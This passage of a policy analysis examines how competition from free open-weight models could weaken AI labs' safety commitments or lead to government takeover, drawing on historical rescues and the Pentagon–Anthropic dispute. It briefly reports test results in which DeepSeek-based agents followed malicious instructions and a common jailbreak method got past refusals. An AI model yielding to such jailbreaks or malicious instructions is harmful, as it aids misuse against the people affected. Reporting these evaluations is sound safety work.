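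Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because, if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful ones would set the pace.

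An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the speed of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk |
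| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case | Match or exceed the competitors' protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two commitments would no longer apply if even one open-weight lab released a highly capable model without a convincing safety case. Anthropic would then no longer be alone in the lead, and it could not say that every competitor was careful. Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, so the appendix sets a minimum. The pause of November 30 shows that the company is willing to act without waiting for its rivals.

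This flexibility is older than the current price competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writes that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company will not keep, but raises the concern that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies.

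The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* similarly said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted comparable ones. Unlike OpenAI's framework, it did not list conditions that the company would have to meet first.

The clauses in all three policies depend on what rivals do, and none refers to profits. A free model could therefore lead a closed lab to weaken its safeguards even if the lab had lost no customers to it.

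### How careful are open-weight developers?

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing office, reported on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer. AI agents based on those models were 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions, according to CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026). When the testers used a common method of getting past refusals, DeepSeek's model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

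Those models are more than a year old, and DeepSeek has released several generations since. According to CNAS, a Washington think tank, the US Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all weeks or months late. CNAS regards Chinese AI as a serious threat to national security and wants the government to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each release. Outsiders know little about how the safeguards of Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 compare with those of Claude.

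Independent safety grades show the same pattern. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Zhipu and DeepSeek each got an F. By December the two Chinese companies had risen to the D range. Part of each grade depends on what a company discloses, so a developer that does careful work in private would score badly. Meta and xAI also received Ds, which suggests the divide does not simply follow nationality.

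Open-weight developers also differ from one another. Mistral held back Large 4 for about three weeks while outsiders tested it. Amazon and Google sell to large companies and have a reputation to protect whether or not they publish weights. But a developer that publishes weights gives up safeguards that a hosted service can add, such as monitoring for misuse and closing accounts, so even a careful developer has less control over how its model is used.

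### When the opposing view holds

The opposing view is most convincing for safety work that protects a lab's own customers or systems, or that a regulator can check. Labs should keep funding legally required tests, reliable coding agents and secure containers for experiments through a price war, as long as they stay in business. The view is much less convincing for research that protects people who aren't customers. That research depends on founders who want it and investors who tolerate it, and both would face a harder choice about funding it if money became scarce.

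It also requires free models to stay behind closed ones in the most dangerous capabilities, or to have safeguards that still work after release. Free models may not stay behind for long. OpenAI concluded on September 1, 2026, that its Astra model had reached a critical level of cyber risk. If Chinese developers are still about six months behind, one of them could have a comparable model by March 2027, or perhaps later if the most dangerous skills are harder to copy than ordinary coding. If that developer published the model's weights without effective safeguards, OpenAI would have its first strong grounds for using the clause about rivals.

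## Could falling profits lead a government to take over an AI lab?

A government might take over an AI lab because the lab is failing, or because it has become too powerful to leave alone. Falling profits matter mainly in the first case, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is close to failure. In 2026 the US government moved closer to controlling or part-owning AI companies, but the causes were a dispute over military use and the hope of sharing large profits. Free models make a lab's failure more likely, but they also weaken some of the reasons for taking it over.

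### A plan to rescue failed labs

The fullest case for a rescue is *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August 2026 essay by the computer security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. Schneier and Sanders want Washington to turn both labs into public agencies if investors decide that the labs will never earn a good return.

Their reasons include most of the concerns about free models. Models lose their value within months and perform similarly, and business customers are learning to use fewer tokens. Perhaps most importantly, in their view, open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only a few months behind the labs' own. Their argument does not depend on Chinese subsidies, which they do not mention.

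Schneier and Sanders would split each lab in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, which already manages about $200 billion of research and development. Local or regional public bodies would run the computing side like a water or electricity utility, with strictly regulated prices. Shareholders would get no bailout, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

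The plan could fail because of that last condition. Most federal civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year, while the best-paid AI researchers earn millions, and Google or Meta could hire them the week after a takeover. The government would then own models that, according to the essay, lose their value within months, and it would lack many of the people who could build the next ones.

A takeover would also be expensive. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI's adjusted losses come to about $44 billion a year, more than a fifth of the research portfolio that Congress manages. Lower pay and fewer training runs would reduce the losses, but the public lab would still have to compete with the same free models.

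Investors have not rejected the labs so far, and Anthropic held a record share sale in November, three months after the essay. OpenAI is more likely to be rescued because investors still cover about half of its costs.

### Rolls-Royce, Conrail and General Motors

Governments have rescued large companies before, usually after competition or a bad contract had left them unable to pay their debts.

Rolls-Royce failed in February 1971. To win an order from the American aircraft maker Lockheed, it had promised a new jet engine, the RB211, at a fixed price, but development cost far more than estimated. Britain's Conservative government had promised to stop supporting failing companies, but it nationalized the engine business within weeks because the air force depended on it. The state owned the company until 1987.

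Of the three cases, Conrail is the closest to that of an AI lab losing business to subsidized rivals. Railways in the north-eastern United States lost freight to trucks that ran on publicly built highways, while regulators limited what the railways could charge and which lines they could close. Penn Central, the largest, went bankrupt in 1970. Congress combined it with several other bankrupt railways to form Conrail, which began running trains in 1976. The federal government put in about $7 billion and sold the company in 1987 for less than $2 billion. Conrail became profitable only after Congress loosened price regulation in 1980, so public ownership alone did not fix the railways' finances.

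General Motors went bankrupt in June 2009, after years of high costs, strong foreign competition and a collapse in car sales. The US Treasury invested about $50 billion and took 61 percent of the new company. It left daily decisions to the managers and sold its last shares in December 2013, losing roughly $11 billion on the investment.

These governments acted when a company could no longer pay its bills and no private buyer would keep the essential parts running, not because margins were thin. A failed AI lab would probably have buyers. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that "someone will buy the pieces". Amazon, Google and Microsoft could all afford to, if competition authorities let them. A bankruptcy court could also release the buyer from many of the lab's computing contracts, which would leave the cloud companies with the loss.

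Free models make a rescue less urgent too. When Penn Central failed, factories on its lines could not easily switch to another railway. If free models ruined OpenAI, many of its customers could move to those same models. Washington would have a stronger motive to rescue OpenAI if the best replacements were Chinese, just as Britain did not want to depend on American engines. But Anthropic, Google and Amazon would all have to fall well behind before Chinese models became the best replacements.

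### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to let the military use Claude without restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to comply. Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified work but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

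Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that Hegseth threatened either to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would force military contractors to cut ties with it, or to invoke the Defense Production Act and use its software without its consent. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

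Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. The Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work, but its original power to seize property lapsed in 1953. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress had not passed it to help officials "extort American companies" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026). Using the Act against Anthropic would have meant commanding the company by law rather than nationalizing it.

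The Pentagon chose the supply-chain risk label, and Anthropic sued. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in one case that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company, but in September a federal appeals court upheld the label in a related case by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge replied that a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

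Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

This dispute was about who decides how the military uses a model. Anthropic was still making an operating loss at the time, and Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) called it a $380 billion company, but neither thin margins nor a high valuation caused the dispute.

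Money affected how easily Anthropic could refuse. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, or about four days of its first-quarter revenue. A lab that had lost most of its commercial customers to free models would need such a contract much more and might give up its restrictions to keep it. Falling profits could therefore increase the state's power over a lab without a change of ownership.

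### Gradual control

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects American control to grow in stages:

1. **Visibility.** Labs report incidents and large computing clusters, and let officials test their models.
2. **Conditional permission.** The government influences who may use a dangerous model and whether its developer may release the weights.
3. **Operational integration.** Labs develop some models in secret for the military and give it priority in a crisis.

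Outright nationalization would come only after these stages had failed, or after a crisis. The first stage has begun. A June 2026 executive order asks, but does not require, labs to give officials access to advanced models for 30 days before release. The government's temporary restriction of Anthropic's Fable model that summer was an early attempt at the second stage.

The article lists four events that could speed this up: a model with very dangerous capabilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. It does not include a lab's financial trouble. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn likewise mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with artificial superintelligence, not bankruptcy.

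Strong free models from abroad could be the shock that leads a government to take over a lab, but they would also make a takeover less useful. A joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on China cites an American lab's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Government ownership of Anthropic would not have kept others from getting that capability.

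Causation could also run the other way, with state control reducing a lab's profit margins. The Cairo Review warns that each government intervention makes open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to customers who fear losing access, as happened with Fable.

### Plans for public stakes

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, under which the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their stock, in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, appoint directors and pay dividends to citizens. Sanders argued that the "trillions created by AI" should benefit everyone (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He also wanted the government to be able to block company decisions that could harm Americans.

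President Trump was open to a milder version. "There's so much money and it's so big," he told reporters on June 5, suggesting that the public could receive pieces of the companies. He expected people to like AI better if they benefited from it (Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Altman had first pitched a government stake in OpenAI to Trump in early 2025.

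By July, OpenAI was reportedly proposing to give the US government a 5 percent stake. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington*, wrote that OpenAI hoped to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and over who shares the industry's profits. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reported that Altman wanted every leading AI company to give up the same share. PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by then.

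David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed public ownership because he feared a government could use a central AI to rewrite history, watch citizens and make services depend on approved behaviour. He joked that he could almost support Sanders's bill as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public with predictions of mass unemployment. Lichtenberg objected on financial grounds, writing that a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year would amount to a bailout.

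The US government took a small stake in Intel in August 2025, when it converted $8.9 billion of grants, most of them already promised, into 9.9 percent of the chipmaker. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. Intel's $18.8 billion loss in 2024 made it more willing to accept the deal, and officials wanted to keep advanced chipmaking in the country. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that the administration held stakes in about 20 companies by June 2026.

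| Case | Form of state power | Was the cause thin margins or a high valuation? |
|---|---|---|
| Schneier and Sanders's proposal | Full ownership after a market failure | Thin margins |
| Pentagon dispute | Blacklisting, with a threat of legal command | Neither |
| Bernie Sanders's bill | Half of the shares, with votes and board seats | High valuation |
| Trump's and Altman's ideas | Small stakes, given voluntarily | High valuation, and public distrust of AI |
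| Intel, 2025 | 9.9 percent, with little control | Thin margins, and the wish for domestic chips |

Free models would weaken the case for the two plans based on high valuations, because there would be less wealth to share. They would also make a purchase cheaper. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. Before Anthropic's listing, some investors considered a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Buying the whole company at that price would cost about 30 times what the Treasury invested in General Motors. If free models destroyed 90 percent of that value, the price would still be about three times that investment.

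A government could not easily use emergency powers to avoid this cost. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, because Congress had not authorized it.

### Responses short of ownership

The US government has several milder ways to respond to Chinese open-weight models than taking over a lab. Each would affect the labs' profit margins differently, and the most popular one would probably lower them.

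The House committees' report makes 12 recommendations, including a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, which would protect developers from some liability if they meet set conditions.

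These measures would help the United States depend less on China, but they would do little to support Anthropic's prices. Airbnb, for example, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. If it switched to a free American model, Anthropic would gain nothing, and if the new model were better than Qwen, Anthropic might lose other customers to it. A government that paid for such a model would be subsidizing a rival to its country's labs, though it would also have a domestic substitute if one of them failed.

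The committees would keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). This should raise the closed labs' sales a little. Suppose these restricted areas account for 20 percent of the work that American companies do with Chinese models. If a quarter of that restricted work moved to closed labs and the rest went to American or European open models, the closed labs would gain 5 percent of the work that American companies now do with Chinese models.

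Most users could comply with a ban quickly. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost at least $5,000 each to run. It told the committees that it could replace most of them almost immediately, though one model inside a larger system would take about six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything, so a ban would cost such users money without reducing the developers' revenue.

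A wider ban would raise margins more, but it would face stronger opposition. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and pointed to lower costs across many industries (Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A ban would also be hard to enforce once people have copies. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

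The committees also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list showing buyers which models a product contains. Users of Anysphere's Composer 2 learned that it contained a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the model. Such a list would have almost no direct effect on margins, but it could help closed labs if buyers then avoided products containing Chinese models.

**Action against distillation.** PBS reported that the White House has promised to act against Chinese companies that exploit American models, and that China's embassy called this "unjustified suppression". If Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation to catch up, stopping it could raise the closed labs' profits more than the other measures would, because the closed labs would have longer to recover the cost of each model. A longer lead would make a rescue less likely, but it would also make the labs richer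 and more powerful, which would give the government more reason to want a share of them or control over them.

### Would a state-owned lab spend more on safety?

A public owner could be more careful than shareholders. In the earlier franchise-value example, the lab spent too little on safety because it ignored everyone else's losses. A government could take those losses into account. A public owner could also slow down. Schneier and Sanders want public labs to stop competing through ever larger training runs and to limit training according to its costs and benefits for the public.

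Conrail offers some support for the idea that a public owner with a budget can fix safety problems caused by a company's lack of cash. Penn Central had been so short of money that it neglected its tracks, and freight cars sometimes derailed while standing still. After the takeover, the federal government paid for new rails and ties on a large scale.

But governments have aims besides safety. In the Pentagon dispute, the Defense Department wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, and Anthropic defended the existing ones. If the department had owned Anthropic, Claude would probably have lost both of its limits on military use. A government that feared falling behind China might also push a state-owned lab to move faster.

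A small government stake may have no effect on safety. The US Treasury was General Motors' largest shareholder for more than four years, but it chose not to manage the company and had no special means of discovering that some cars had faulty ignition switches, which could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Some of the company's engineers had known about the fault for years, but the company did not begin to recall the cars until February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares. The company's compensation fund eventually linked 124 deaths to the fault.

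Governments are also harder to regulate than companies. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how publicly and privately owned American facilities followed the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 percent more likely than private ones to break the clean air rules and 20 percent more likely to commit serious violations. Public water utilities had 14 percent more health violations than private ones. Yet public power plants and hospitals that broke the rules were about 20 percent less likely to pay a fine.

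Konisky and Teodoro attribute this to the different pressures on public and private owners. A company that ignores the rules may lose profits. A city utility has no shareholders, and its fines are paid by the same residents the regulator wants to protect. It may also struggle to raise its rates to pay for improvements, and its political leaders can ask other politicians for leniency. The comparison is observational, so other differences between public and private facilities, such as their age or the places they serve, may explain part of the result. It also covers mostly local bodies, while an AI lab would belong to the federal government, which is even harder to punish.

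The factories that made American nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because they were federal and secret, and their work was technically difficult. Private contractors ran them for the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy, which set production targets and also enforced most of the safety rules. At Hanford in Washington state, dozens of underground tanks leaked radioactive waste. In 1989 federal agents raided the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, and its contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The government now expects the remaining clean-up of its nuclear sites to cost more than $500 billion.

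Profit pressure cannot explain this record, since the government paid the contractors' costs and protected them from most liability. Production took priority during the Cold War, and secrecy hid the damage from outsiders. Commercial reactors, by contrast, had a separate regulator that could shut them down, and Hausman found that their safety did not suffer when private owners faced market prices.

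Public ownership does not always lead to neglect of safety. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident. The director of its reactor programme is unusually powerful, with an eight-year term and authority over design, training and operation. The weapons factories had the same owner and faced the same foreign rival, so the difference in safety came from how much power safety officials had over the people who wanted results.

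A nationalized lab could also escape some of the rules that apply to private ones. In 1992 the Supreme Court decided that Ohio could not fine the Department of Energy for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly waived the federal government's immunity. Congress waived it for hazardous waste later that year. California and New York would probably face the same obstacle if they tried to fine a federal AI lab under their safety laws, and victims would find it harder to sue. Any law that nationalized a lab would therefore have to waive that immunity and give an outside regulator the power to stop a training run. Otherwise nationalization might increase the lab's safety budget but leave fewer people able to make it spend the money well.
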